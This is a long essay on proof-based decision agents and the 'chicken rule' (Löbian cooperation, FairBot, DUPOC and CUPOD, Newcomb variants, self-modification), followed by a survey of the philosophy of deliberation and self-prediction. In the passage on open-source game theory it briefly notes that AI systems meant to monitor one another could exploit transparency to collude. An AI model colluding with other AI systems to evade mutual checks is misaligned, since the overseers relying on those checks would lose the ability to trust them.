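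An agent can defeat even a secret prediction if it has time to work out the prediction for itself. David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected to Scriven in 1966 that the agent can't have enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation while the predictor also has enough time to finish it. For example, if a predictor runs program A for a million steps and looks at the output, A can't finish simulating that predictor and then react to the result within the same million steps. These arguments show at most that an agent can defeat a prediction it learns before it acts.

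### What being unpredictable costs

Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma usually have reason to be predictable to each other. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, and an agent that expects the other to match its choice will cooperate. Nesov notes that removing all predictability would therefore hurt both.

The chicken rule makes "I cooperate" unprovable in S, but "if I cooperate, so does she" may still be provable, and an agent needs only the conditional to compare its options. Nesov suggests that controlling an event could mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given one's own decision.

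The other player, though, may want to know whether A will cooperate. Suppose she is a program that cooperates only if S proves that A cooperates. If A follows the chicken rule and S is sound, S never proves which of its two actions A takes. She therefore defects, and A gets at most 1, whether or not it cooperates. A program that returned "cooperate" without any reasoning would have got 2. She might do better with a system stronger than S, in which A's action may be provable, but A can't choose which system she uses.

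### A predictor weaker than the agent

Greater intelligence can hurt an agent in the same way. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor can run for a million steps and the agent for a trillion. The agent can then simulate the predictor and learn whether the closed box is full. Whether it is full or empty, taking both boxes brings 1,000 more than taking only the closed one, so the agent takes both.

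The predictor has no time to run the agent, but the reasoning in the last paragraph is short enough for it to follow. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have got a million.

Nesov proposes a tentative repair. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box, fills the closed box if it finds one, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The agent applies a finite diagonal step to the predictor. It spends up to M steps searching for a proof that the predictor fills the box, and takes both boxes if it finds one.

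If the agent found such a proof, it would take both boxes even though the predictor had proved that it takes only one. Sound reasoning rules this out, so the agent finds no such proof in those M steps. It then compares its options without knowing whether the box is full. If it can prove early that taking one box implies a full box, it takes one box. It may also have become simple enough for the weak predictor to prove that it will.

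Wei Dai doubted that this could work. If the predictor fills the box, a record of its run proves that it does, and an agent that checks every proof up to that length must find that proof. Nesov replied that the agent decides long before then. If the predictor runs for a million steps, M might be ten thousand. The agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor, but it does well by acting before it uses most of that power.

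Wei Dai also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and thought the approach might fail on this question. Nesov answered that he was collecting uses of one trick and had no complete algorithm. He suggested that perhaps the agent should make every fact unpredictable, as long as the fact stays predictable given the agent's decision. He left open the problem of proving that the agent takes one box and that the predictor foresees this. The plan depends on the agent finding the right conditional quickly, and he did not prove that it would.

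### Programs that prove their own cooperation

Another family of programs cooperates by being as predictable as possible. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they play. Earlier authors had found a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself but defects against any program written even slightly differently. The paper's FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

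FairBot cooperates with its own copy, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. The code makes it provable in PA that if PA proves FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then it does. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Each player earns 2 instead of 1 through the same circular reasoning that cost an agent five dollars earlier.

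The two programs needn't be identical to cooperate. Let P be "the first cooperates" and Q "the second cooperates". PA proves □P → Q and □Q → P from the two programs' code. A proof of "P and Q" would contain proofs of both, so PA also proves □(P and Q) → (P and Q), and Löb's theorem yields "P and Q". FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate, and so do some that use different formal systems.

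FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof, in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues don't claim that rational agents in general will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

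In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) prove similar results for programs that search only proofs of up to k characters. Their DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a FairBot with this limit, and for large k it cooperates with its copy. It finds a short circular proof, supplied by a bounded form of Löb's theorem, rather than a written-out record of its own run, which would be far longer than k. When Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

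The mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), sounds friendlier but defects against its own copy, because the same theorem supplies a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a particular formal system, with a computer-checked proof. The system treats the labels "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping them throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in DUPOC's code produces CUPOD. The two programs' proof searches therefore both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

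DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify within k characters, so it defects against a program that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to verify within that limit. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player observes, the only stable outcomes (in pure strategies) are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In their experiments, more transparency brought more cooperation. They don't think this is always good, because AI systems meant to check on one another could use transparency to collude.

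### Why the proof does them no harm

When DUPOC plays against a copy of itself, S proves that DUPOC cooperates. S therefore also proves "if DUPOC defects, it gets a million", along with every other conditional that begins "if DUPOC defects". An agent that ranked its options by proved utility could act on one of these conditionals. DUPOC searches only for a proof of one sentence about what its opponent does, and takes a fixed action if it finds that proof. Its code doesn't refer to payoffs, and Duclaux and colleagues say the same of the programs in their swapping argument.

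The protection disappears if a program acts on the wrong kind of conditional. Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, they ask what happens when it plays an unconditional cooperator, and their answer is mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues report that this is wrong, because Löb's theorem implies that DIMCID defects.

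The mistake is the 5-and-10 problem again. S proves that the opponent always cooperates, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" can be true only if DIMCID defects. DIMCID is in effect looking for a proof that it will defect, and it defects if it finds one. For large k the proof exists. A program meant to guard against exploitation thus defects against an opponent that would never exploit it, on the strength of a spurious counterfactual. (In this game the error happens to pay, since defecting against a cooperator brings 3.)

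CIMCIC, another of Critch and colleagues' programs, uses the opposite conditional and does well. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If S had a short proof that CIMCIC defects, the conditional would be provable too, because its premise would be provably false. CIMCIC would then cooperate, making S wrong. CIMCIC therefore has half of the chicken rule built in. S can still prove that CIMCIC *will* cooperate, and does so when CIMCIC plays against a copy of itself.

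## Can an agent that follows the rule trust its own reasoning?

Anyone who follows Slepnev's two lemmas can prove that his agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but the agent's own system, S, can't. S can prove just as much about the code of A and U as an outsider can, so the outsider's only advantage is the assumption that S is sound, though a much weaker assumption would be enough.

### How little is missing

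Suppose A can take one box or both. In the chicken step, it asks the oracle first whether S proves that A doesn't take both boxes, and then whether S proves that A doesn't take just one. Commenters under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out when the oracle could answer yes.

If S is inconsistent, it proves everything. The first answer is yes, and A takes both boxes.

If S is consistent but proves that S is inconsistent, the first answer is no, because only an inconsistent S can prove that A doesn't take the action that A checks first. The second answer is then yes, as with the unsound system described earlier, and A takes one box.

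If S doesn't prove its own inconsistency, both answers are no. S must then be consistent, and the first check stops A only if S is inconsistent, so the first answer is no. If the second answer were yes, S would prove that A takes one box unless the first check stops it. S would also prove that A doesn't take one box, so it would prove that the first check stops A, and therefore that S is inconsistent. This contradicts the assumption, so the second answer is also no. A then compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box.

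The same reasoning works if A checks the actions in the other order.

| | A checks "both boxes" first | A checks "one box" first |
|---|---|---|
| S is inconsistent | both boxes | one box |
| S is consistent but proves that it isn't | one box | both boxes |
| S doesn't prove that it is inconsistent | one box | one box |

S can prove every entry in this table, but it can't prove which row is true. In the middle column, A takes one box exactly when S is consistent, and S proves this equivalence. So S can't prove A's decision for the same reason that it can't prove its own consistency, and adding the axiom "S is consistent" is enough to predict A. In the right-hand column, the extra axiom must also rule out the second row, so it must state that S doesn't prove its own inconsistency, or equivalently that S plus "S is consistent" is consistent.

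*Modal Chicken*, a post about the ordinary game of chicken, calls these systems PA+1, PA+2, and so on. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. When S is PA, PA+2 proves that A takes one box, whichever action A checks first. Repeating the argument for each further action shows that PA+n is enough for n actions.

The agent in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* is a formula of arithmetic with no separate oracle, so nobody has to assume that S describes the oracle correctly. The post's first lemma gives the same three cases: the agent takes D if PA is inconsistent, takes C if PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, and otherwise never plays chicken. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the agent, both do the same thing in every case, so PA can prove that they match without proving what either one does.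 Slepnev briefly argued that S can't prove that A acts like a certain opponent, because S can't rule out that A plays chicken. Slepnev withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that by this reasoning S couldn't prove A()=A() either.

### Moving up a level

Switching A's reasoning to PA+2, which can predict the original A, doesn't let A predict itself. Suppose its designer uses PA+2 only for step 2, where A compares its options, and leaves the chicken step in PA. PA+2 proves that this chicken step never fires, so in PA+2, A provably behaves the same as an agent without the step. With an unlucky search order, A can again find a proof that leads it to take the five. The chicken step therefore has to use PA+2 too, but that makes A a new program, and proving what the new program does takes PA+4.

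A consistent system S can't have an axiom that everything it proves is true. With such an axiom, S would prove □P → P ("if S proves P, then P") for every sentence P, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove every P, including false ones. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same problem in the logics that philosophers and game theorists commonly use for knowledge. These logics have an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also consider sentences such as "if I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", the other standard axioms imply that it knows everything, including contradictions. Ahrenbach concludes that these logics can't describe human-like reasoners and proposes weaker ones.

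One of Slepnev's readers thought the oracle was at fault. If a program returns b when S proves that it returns a, and returns a otherwise, then S either proves something false about the program or fails to prove something true. The reader felt that such a system didn't deserve to be called an oracle. Slepnev replied that every oracle studied in theoretical computer science fails to answer some questions about programs that use it. The oracle only has to answer enough of them for A to decide.

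This seems right, and the regress is ordinary incompleteness. The rule adds a link between the action and a sentence that S can't prove. Nesov describes the agent as making itself just complicated enough that its own system can't reason about its decision. S could prove what a program that simply returned "one box" would do.

The logician Sergei Artemov disputes the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), he identifies the consistency of PA with a series of sentences, and argues that the single sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0=1" is stronger in PA than that series. Even if he is right, this wouldn't help S predict A, because the oracle's "no" means that no number encodes a proof of A()≠a, which is a single sentence of the stronger kind.

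A stronger agent can also do worse. In one version of Newcomb's problem in *Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles*, the predictor correctly predicts the agent. The agent proves that taking one box brings the million, so it takes only that box. In another version, the predictor reasons in standard set theory, and the agent has an oracle for PA plus every true sentence of the form "all numbers have this checkable property". Those sentences include a statement of consistency for every consistent system. The predictor proves that this agent will take both boxes whether or not the closed one is full, so it leaves that box empty.

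### Facts that reveal the action

An agent's system can also grow when the agent observes something. A commenter asked Slepnev what would happen if A watched a copy of itself act, and gave the example of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if she reliably predicts that he will pay her once there. In town, couldn't the traveller prove that he will pay?

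Suppose he follows the chicken rule and adds whatever he observes to S. If he reached town, he would add "the driver rescued me". Since she rescues only people who pay, he could then prove that he pays, and the rule would make him refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert, so he loses the ride even though the rule is triggered only in her prediction. The proof that he pays is unsound because it relies on the false axiom that she rescued him.

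An updateless agent avoids this because it chooses its policy before adding the observation. S alone proves that a policy of paying leads to a rescue and a policy of refusing doesn't, so the agent pays. An agent can safely learn its action after taking it. Once A has taken one box, for example, it can add "I took one box" to S and use the larger system for its next decision, as long as the next chicken step also uses the larger system.

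### An action the agent can't rule out

The rule suggests calling an action possible if the agent's own reasoning doesn't prove that the agent won't take it. If S is sound, every action on A's list is possible in this sense. This is compatible with determinism. A's code fixes what A returns, so "A takes both boxes" is false. PA+2 proves that it is false, but S doesn't. Slepnev wrote that the oracle keeps determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

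Nesov called the construction less interesting than he had suspected. In the same comment, he wondered whether an agent that made itself incomprehensible to S would amount to a "formalization of free will by an act of then-mysterious free will".

However, this kind of possibility isn't enough for free will. A program could take both boxes if S is inconsistent and one box otherwise, without ever looking at the payoffs. S can't rule out either action, so both are possible by the definition. S even proves that this program always acts as A does in the middle column of the table. But the program isn't choosing anything. Unlike the program, A would act differently if the payoffs were different, and the definition doesn't mention that.

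The definition also depends on which system the agent uses. A weaker S leaves more actions possible, and a system with no axioms about A would leave all of them possible, so the definition describes what the agent can't prove, not what it is able to do. The philosopher Doyle concludes from undecidability that humans are very likely fundamentally unpredictable and therefore free. That doesn't follow for A, whose actions we can predict using PA+2.

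The agent also can't have both open options and a proof that its reasoning can be trusted. In the middle column, S proves that A takes both boxes only if S is inconsistent. So taking both boxes remains possible for A only because S can't rule out its own inconsistency. If S could prove the sentence that rules out the first two rows, it would also prove which action A takes, and A would then do something else.

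### What the agent gives up

In a single decision, the agent loses little of the self-knowledge that Benson-Tilsen worries about. When S is PA, it still proves that A takes one box if PA+1 is consistent, which is nearly a prediction. The agent is better off without some of what it loses, such as the proof that A takes the five, but the rule also removes harmless self-knowledge.

The loss matters more when one decision depends on another. Suppose today's agent can buy a ticket for a concert tomorrow, and the ticket is worth something only if tomorrow's agent goes. Tomorrow's agent will follow the chicken rule with the same S. Going is clearly better for anyone with a ticket, but S can't prove that tomorrow's agent will go. S therefore doesn't prove that buying the ticket leads to any particular utility, and Slepnev's agent fails at step 2.

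Today's agent could use PA+2 if tomorrow's used PA. But if the agent faced a decision like this every day for thirty days, it would have to start with PA+58 and drop two levels each night, reaching PA on the last day with no levels left to drop. Choosing one policy for all thirty days works better, because S then has to prove only what each complete policy would lead to.

### Would it keep the rule?

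Benson-Tilsen's second worry is that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. The paper leaves this question open. Deleting the rule can cost the agent money, even though the rule never fires.

Suppose that, before meeting the two bills, A must choose a program to replace itself. It can choose its present program, the same program without the chicken step and with an unlucky search order, or a program that returns "ten". S proves that the second program gets 5 and the third gets 10. S can't prove what the first one gets, because that depends on which row of the table is true. Slepnev's agent would therefore break down. If it counted an unproved utility as 0, it would pick the program that returns "ten". If that program weren't available, it would pick the second program and get five dollars, when keeping its present program would have brought ten.

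An agent that already knows its world loses nothing by replacing the rule with the right constant program. The rule is more useful to an agent that must fix its code before it knows which world it will face. Benson-Tilsen's theorem about search orders covers a situation like this one, but its proof assumes that PA is sound. A designer who accepts this assumption has a good reason to keep the search order that serves the same purpose as the rule, but an agent that reasons in PA can't use the theorem to justify keeping it.

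To settle the question, someone would have to specify which rewrites are available, which worlds the new program might face, and which system it would use. They would then have to show, in the agent's own system, that keeping the rule does at least as well as every alternative. In the example of the two bills, PA+2 can prove that a program following the rule in PA takes the ten. But this doesn't help with a successor that uses PA+2 itself, and an agent that always chose a successor with a weaker system would run out of levels, as in the example of the thirty days of tickets.

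An agent that doesn't insist on proof might do better. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes Christiano's idea of assigning probabilities to sentences that a system can neither prove nor disprove, including sentences about those probabilities. The post's example is "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Any probability other than 30% would refute itself, as the positive probabilities did in the earlier example of the ten. A probability of 30% works because the agent can be certain that its probability is within any given margin of 30% without being certain which side of 30% it is on.

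An agent of this kind could be confident in its successor without a proof. If it is 99% sure the third row of the table is correct, keeping the rule has an expected value of at least 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = $9.95, compared with $5 for the program without the chicken step, so it would keep the rule. This example assumes the successor still chooses by proofs. If it also used Christiano's probabilities, the rule might guarantee only an infinitesimal probability for each action, and the $9.95 would no longer follow.

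## Can a person deliberate about what she already knows she will do?

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving in advance what it will do. Many philosophers have thought that people need no such rule, because someone who already knows what she will do can't deliberate about it. According to David Hunt's *Omniprescient Agency* (1992), many regard this principle as about as secure as any truth. Its supporters include Carl Ginet (1962), Richard Taylor (1964), and Hampshire and Hart in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958).

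The principle rarely rules out deliberation for people, since they know little about their futures, and most of what they do know (that the sun will rise, for example) isn't up to them. But it implies that an all-knowing God could never deliberate, since he would foresee all of his own actions.

Taylor used the principle to argue against determinism. *Taylor's Deliberation Argument* (Lee 2004) summarizes his reasoning: we can deliberate about what we will do; if it is possible to know beforehand what we will do, we can't deliberate about it; if determinism is true, it is possible to know; so determinism is false. But the second premise is much stronger than the principle. A diner can still choose from a menu even if a brain scientist could have worked out her order. At most, knowing it herself would stop her, and determinism doesn't give her that knowledge.

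### Making up one's mind

The classical argument for the principle goes roughly like this:

1. To decide to do something is to make up one's mind that one will do it, and so to pass from not knowing whether one will do it to knowing.
2. Nobody can pass from not knowing to knowing something she already knows.
3. So nobody can decide to do what she already knows she will do.
4. To deliberate is to reason with the aim of deciding.
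5. So deliberating about what one already knows one will do can't achieve its aim.

The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which is Ginet's view of decision as Kapitan (1986) reports it in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*. Premise 2 is trivial, and premise 4 is close to a definition.

Premise 1 misleadingly makes deciding look like finding something out. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares two players who each expect to lose a match. One expects to lose because her opponent is better. The other has decided to throw the match. They reached the same belief by answering different questions. The first player asked whether she *will* lose, which she could ask about anybody, and answered with evidence. The second asked whether *to* lose, which she can ask only about herself, and answered with reasons for losing. A player who has answered the first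 question may not have answered the second.

Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, makes a similar objection to Ginet. Believing and intending must differ somehow. They may have different contents, so that the belief is "I will do it" and the intention is more like "let me do it", or they may be different attitudes to the same content. Either way, a person can have the belief without the intention, so a decision can still add the intention.

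In a more extreme example from Hieronymi, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but her belief doesn't make her walk, and no amount of learning about the chip is the same as deciding to walk. To walk intentionally, she still has to make that decision, and she will make it because something about walking seems good to her.

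This is a good reason to reject premise 1. But a defender can drop that premise and still hold that deciding, though different from predicting, is impossible or pointless once the agent is certain what she will do.

### Four claims

The slogan "you can't know what you will do before you decide" can mean at least four things:

- **No knowledge at all.** Before a person decides, she can't know what she will do.
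- **No independent evidence.** She can know it from her decision, or from the reasons that lead to it, but not from evidence such as her past record or somebody else's word.
- **No knowledge while deliberating.** She may have known it earlier, but to deliberate she must give up the knowledge or lose sight of it.
- **No use as a reason.** She may know it throughout, but the knowledge mustn't count in her decision.

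The least plausible version of the requirement bans all advance knowledge of one's own decision. Someone who is offered the job she has wanted for years knows, before thinking about the offer, that she will accept it. A defender may reply that she has in effect already decided, but she may not yet have considered the offer, so this reply makes it hard to say what deciding is.

Taylor argued that a person can know what she will do in only two ways, by inferring it or by deciding it, and that she can't deliberate in either case. Hunt answers that people also get beliefs about their future actions from tea leaves, hypnosis or a blow on the head. But a defender of Taylor could count reading tea leaves as bad inference, and a blow on the head doesn't produce knowledge. Taylor's argument is weaker where it assumes that a person who infers her action must treat it as independent of her deliberation,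 because she may infer it from how she expects to deliberate.

Supporters also disagree about what they are ruling out. Some deny that a deliberator can be certain of her choice, while others deny that she can believe or know what it will be (Rabinowicz, *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*). A more radical view, that she can't even give it a probability, needs separate arguments. Rabinowicz also describes a milder reading, on which a person can switch between predicting and choosing but can't do both at once. Her mind might keep such predictions away from the part that makes choices. This would explain how she could be certain yesterday of what she would choose today, still remember the evidence, and not be certain while she is choosing.

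Even a ban on certainty alone would affect game theory. Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, which implies that each player knows she is rational. If she can work out which moves are irrational, she knows she won't make them, even though they are among her options. Rabinowicz thinks game theorists usually need only a weaker assumption, that each player believes the *others* are rational, believes that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on.

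### Reopening the question

People seem to deliberate about things they have already settled, but an example of Kapitan's does little to undermine the principle. A hiker at a fork in the path decides to go left and then keeps thinking about the benefits of going right. Kapitan says that if the hiker is only looking for reasons to support his choice, he is no longer deliberating about whether to go left. If he begins to doubt the choice, he may deliberate again, but he then loses his belief that he will go left, because that belief rested on his decision.

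In Kapitan's other example, a Mr. Hawkins decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44 the plan has slipped his mind, and he wonders whether to play golf or go bowling. He hasn't abandoned his decision, because he readily accepts the reminder a minute later. So at 2:44 he is deliberating about whether to go bowling while still believing that he will, in the sense in which people believe things they aren't thinking about.

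Defenders of the principle can accommodate Mr. Hawkins by restricting it to knowledge that a person has consciously in mind. Kapitan prefers to require that a deliberator assume she does not yet have a belief about which option she will take. Mr. Hawkins meets this condition because he has forgotten that he has such a belief.

### How a determinist can deliberate

Taylor, Ginet and Peter van Inwagen hold that a deliberator must not only be ignorant of what she will choose but also assume that nothing has yet determined her choice. On their view, a determinist contradicts herself whenever she deliberates. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* contrasts this view with that of Kapitan and Daniel Dennett, who think deliberation requires only "epistemic openness", meaning that the options are open as far as the deliberator can tell.

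Kapitan points out that a determinist believes that the past has fixed whatever she will do, but needn't believe of any particular option that the past has fixed *it*. In his account, a person regards an action as open when she assumes two things:

- **Efficacy.** She would do it if she chose to, and otherwise wouldn't.
- **Contingency.** Nothing she believes settles whether she will do it.

Kapitan's example of Nadia in an ice cream shop shows why efficacy isn't enough. Nadia would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but she dislikes it and it gives her a rash. She believes these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't deliberate about it.

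Suppose Nadia is choosing among 32 flavours of ice cream, and an astrologer has convinced her that the stars have already ruled out her choosing one of them, without telling her which. If deliberating required her to assume that each choice was undetermined, she couldn't deliberate and would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan thinks she can sensibly go on deliberating, because she is hungry, knows what she likes, and will get a flavour only by choosing one, and this seems right. A full determinist ordering one flavour is in the same position, except that she thinks the past has ruled out 31 of them.

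Later philosophers have proposed similar conditions. Derk Pereboom argues that a deliberator must not be certain which option she will take, and must believe that she would act on whatever she judged best. Dana Nelkin puts more weight on the deliberator's belief that her deliberation will explain what she does.

Van Inwagen tests these accounts with the case of a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. He seems unable to deliberate about which door to leave by, though he can deliberate about which to try. A determinist also believes that all but one of her options are closed, without knowing which, so the accounts must explain why she can deliberate. Kapitan distinguishes the two cases by efficacy. If the man chose the locked door, he wouldn't get out, whereas the determinist believes that she would get any flavour she chose. *Pereboom's Defense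 of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) calls Pereboom's defence the most sophisticated so far, but argues that it still can't explain why deliberation is irrational in one case and appropriate in the other. Since the efficacy condition deals with the locked door, the objection needs a case in which the agent would get whichever option she chose, but deliberation still seems pointless.

David Velleman explained the sense of freedom differently in his 1989 paper on what he called epistemic freedom. He holds that an intention is a belief about what one will do, and that this belief tends to make itself true. The hiker at the fork will be correct whether he settles on "I will go left" or "I will go right". The past may already have fixed which way he goes, but he doesn't have to give one particular answer to be correct. Velleman thinks people mistake this freedom in what they can correctly say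 for freedom from causes. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that accounts like his can use ordinary beliefs alone to explain why people seem free to themselves even if they aren't.

Velleman's view preserves part of Ginet's idea that deciding is coming to know something. The decision ends in a belief about what the agent will do, but that belief helps cause her to do it. This works only to the extent that such beliefs are self-fulfilling, and someone who seldom keeps his resolutions can't rely on that.

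### From "I will" to "I must"

Under Kapitan's contingency condition, a determinist can deliberate, but not about a choice she is already certain of. If a woman believes that she will accept an offer, something she believes settles whether she will accept it, so according to Kapitan she can't regard accepting as open.

Hunt agrees that it is futile to form an intention to do something one believes is unavoidable or impossible. But he asks why a rational person should infer "I can't do anything else" from "I will accept", and considers three arguments for that inference.

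The simplest argument that she must accept is that if she is going to accept, then she is going to accept. That conditional is a tautology, so it is necessary, but it doesn't follow that her accepting is necessary. Another argument is that it was already true before she was born that she would accept, and nobody can change the past. Hunt replies that this truth is about the past only in its wording, since it depends entirely on what she later does. The remaining argument is that an infallible God believed before she was born that she would accept. Hunt takes this one more seriously, because a past belief is a real past event. He concludes that knowing one's own future actions is a problem for a rational agent only if this theological argument works.

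Hunt suspects that the principle seems obvious because people are drawn to the simplest argument. He compares that argument to the reasoning of a soldier in a foxhole, who reasons that keeping his head down is useless if a bullet is going to hit him and unnecessary if it isn't. The soldier forgets that whether a bullet hits him may depend on where his head is.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowing about an action makes it unavoidable. It is less effective against Kapitan, whose claim is instead that a question isn't open for someone who already has the answer. The dispute is then about whether deliberation requires that the answer be unknown or only that it depend on the deliberation.

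### The happy cases

Hieronymi argues that dependence is enough. Discussions of this subject usually concern people who expect to behave badly, so her April 2026 draft starts with "happy cases", in which a person predicts that she will do what she has strong reason to do. The person is certain that she will take the job or marry her partner, and it would be unreasonable for her not to decide to.

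Hieronymi separates being certain of an outcome from believing that it is "impervious" to one's efforts. Her examples, with Kapitan's hiker added, fill all four combinations:

| | Depends on the person's decision | Doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | She will take the job she wants | She will die some day |
| **Uncertain** | Which path the hiker will take | Whether a genetic condition will become a terminal illness |

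Deciding about the outcome makes sense in the left-hand column, even when the outcome is certain, but is usually pointless in the right-hand column, even if the chance of the illness is only 30%. One exception is a case Hunt imagines in *Omniprescient Agency*, in which someone believes that a Dr. X is about to control his brain and make him give money to Amnesty International. He might still form the intention to give, because he wants to take part in a good cause intentionally.

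One objection to Hieronymi is that a deliberator must regard both answers as possible, and so can't be certain of either. She replies that settling a question requires rejecting the other answer, but doesn't require treating it as a real possibility. Someone who works out whether two times two is four rejects the answer "no" without seriously imagining that two times two isn't four.

Another objection is that the person is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi partly concedes this. If a woman predicts whether she will take the job by thinking about how good it is, she may make the decision while predicting it. To avoid this, Hieronymi needs an example in which the person's certainty doesn't come from her own view of the reasons.

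She therefore imagines a woman who is told by her best friend, with confidence, that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and says, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is complicated, and she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she thinks it over, she slowly comes to see them that way. She doesn't need to set the prediction aside, and her progress strengthens her trust in her friend.

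In a stranger version, a woman pays the neuroscientists to make sure she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning, before 7:30, she decides to stay on the couch with her coffee, though she is still confident they will somehow change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go, and goes. She was able to decide without ever losing confidence in the scientists.

The adoption case is the stronger of the two, because nobody interferes with the woman's mind. A defender could say that if she really has no doubt, she is only looking for reasons to support a settled conclusion, as the hiker did after choosing left. But unlike the hiker, she hasn't formed an intention yet. Her friend's prediction also rests on how she will think, so it might fail if she stopped thinking because she already knew the answer. The case therefore counts against the claims that she can't know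 her choice from somebody else's word and that she can't know it while deliberating. A defender can still reserve the word "deliberation" for reasoning by someone in doubt, but that makes the principle true by definition and doesn't show that a person who is certain has nothing left to decide.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, defends the weaker claim that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. A bookmaker taking bets on whether someone will keep a resolution can estimate her chances as he would a lottery ticket's. If she thinks about herself this way while deciding, she treats something that is up to her as if it weren't, and may cause herself to fail. Hieronymi can accept this, because the mistake is to treat the outcome as not up to her, which a person can do whether or not she is certain what she will do.

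The friend predicts an adoption because she expects the woman to find the reasons for it convincing, and she would have predicted something else if the reasons had been worse. In the 5-and-10 problem, by contrast, S proved from the programs' code alone, including the order of A's search, that A takes the five. The value of the ten played no part in the proof. A person's knowledge of her choice may rest on the reasons for it, but a program's proof may rest only on its code, so Hieronymi's happy cases don't show that A could safely do without the chicken rule.

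### Professor Procrastinate

Using a prediction as a reason can also be harmless. Hieronymi's example is a whistle-blower who agrees to testify partly because she is certain that she will tell the truth when the time comes. The example shows that a person may use predictions of her own later decisions. It doesn't show that "I will testify" is a reason to testify, because she is certain only of what she will do *if* she testifies, and not yet of whether she will testify.

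This matters for Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in these debates, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he will keep putting it off and never write it. Hieronymi says that his problem is a conflict between his reasons, which support a future in which he writes the review, and his evidence that he won't. Another common diagnosis is that he goes wrong by predicting a choice that he ought simply to make. But the whistle-blower also predicts her own later choice, and there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

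The best solution is to change the evidence, for example by making a side bet that he will lose if he doesn't finish. If nothing like that would work, Hieronymi thinks he should decline the invitation. Just resolving more firmly to finish would be irresponsible, since other people are relying on the review.

Working around one's own weakness is sometimes wrong. Hieronymi discusses two versions of a case by Stephen White, in which Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later. In one version, he tells it now to impress the popular crowd, since he will tell it eventually anyway. In the other, he tells it now because it would do his friend more harm if it came out later. Pierre makes the same prediction in both versions, but only the first seems clearly wrong. White explains the difference by saying that people mustn't use their own expected wrongdoing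 as an opportunity to get something they would otherwise have to give up. Hieronymi's explanation is that in the first version, Pierre acts now on the kind of reason that he thinks would be a bad reason for telling the secret later.

Sometimes a person can't avoid facing a temptation that he was certain he would give in to. If he gives in intentionally, he still has to decide to, even though he predicted that he would. Hieronymi regards giving in as ordinary weakness of will. It becomes what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith if he pretends that the prediction had already settled the matter and that he had no part in it.

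## Can a person give a probability to her own choice while she deliberates?

A woman deciding between two jobs might think there is a 70% chance that she will take the one near her family. According to the crowding-out thesis, she can't coherently think this while she deliberates. Wolfgang Spohn argued for the thesis in 1977, and Isaac Levi defended it from 1989 on under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

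The ban on certainty rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1, whereas the crowding-out thesis says she can't give any job a probability at all, even 50%. The thesis covers only the choice she is making now, so Levi lets her give probabilities to what other people will do and to what she will choose next year.

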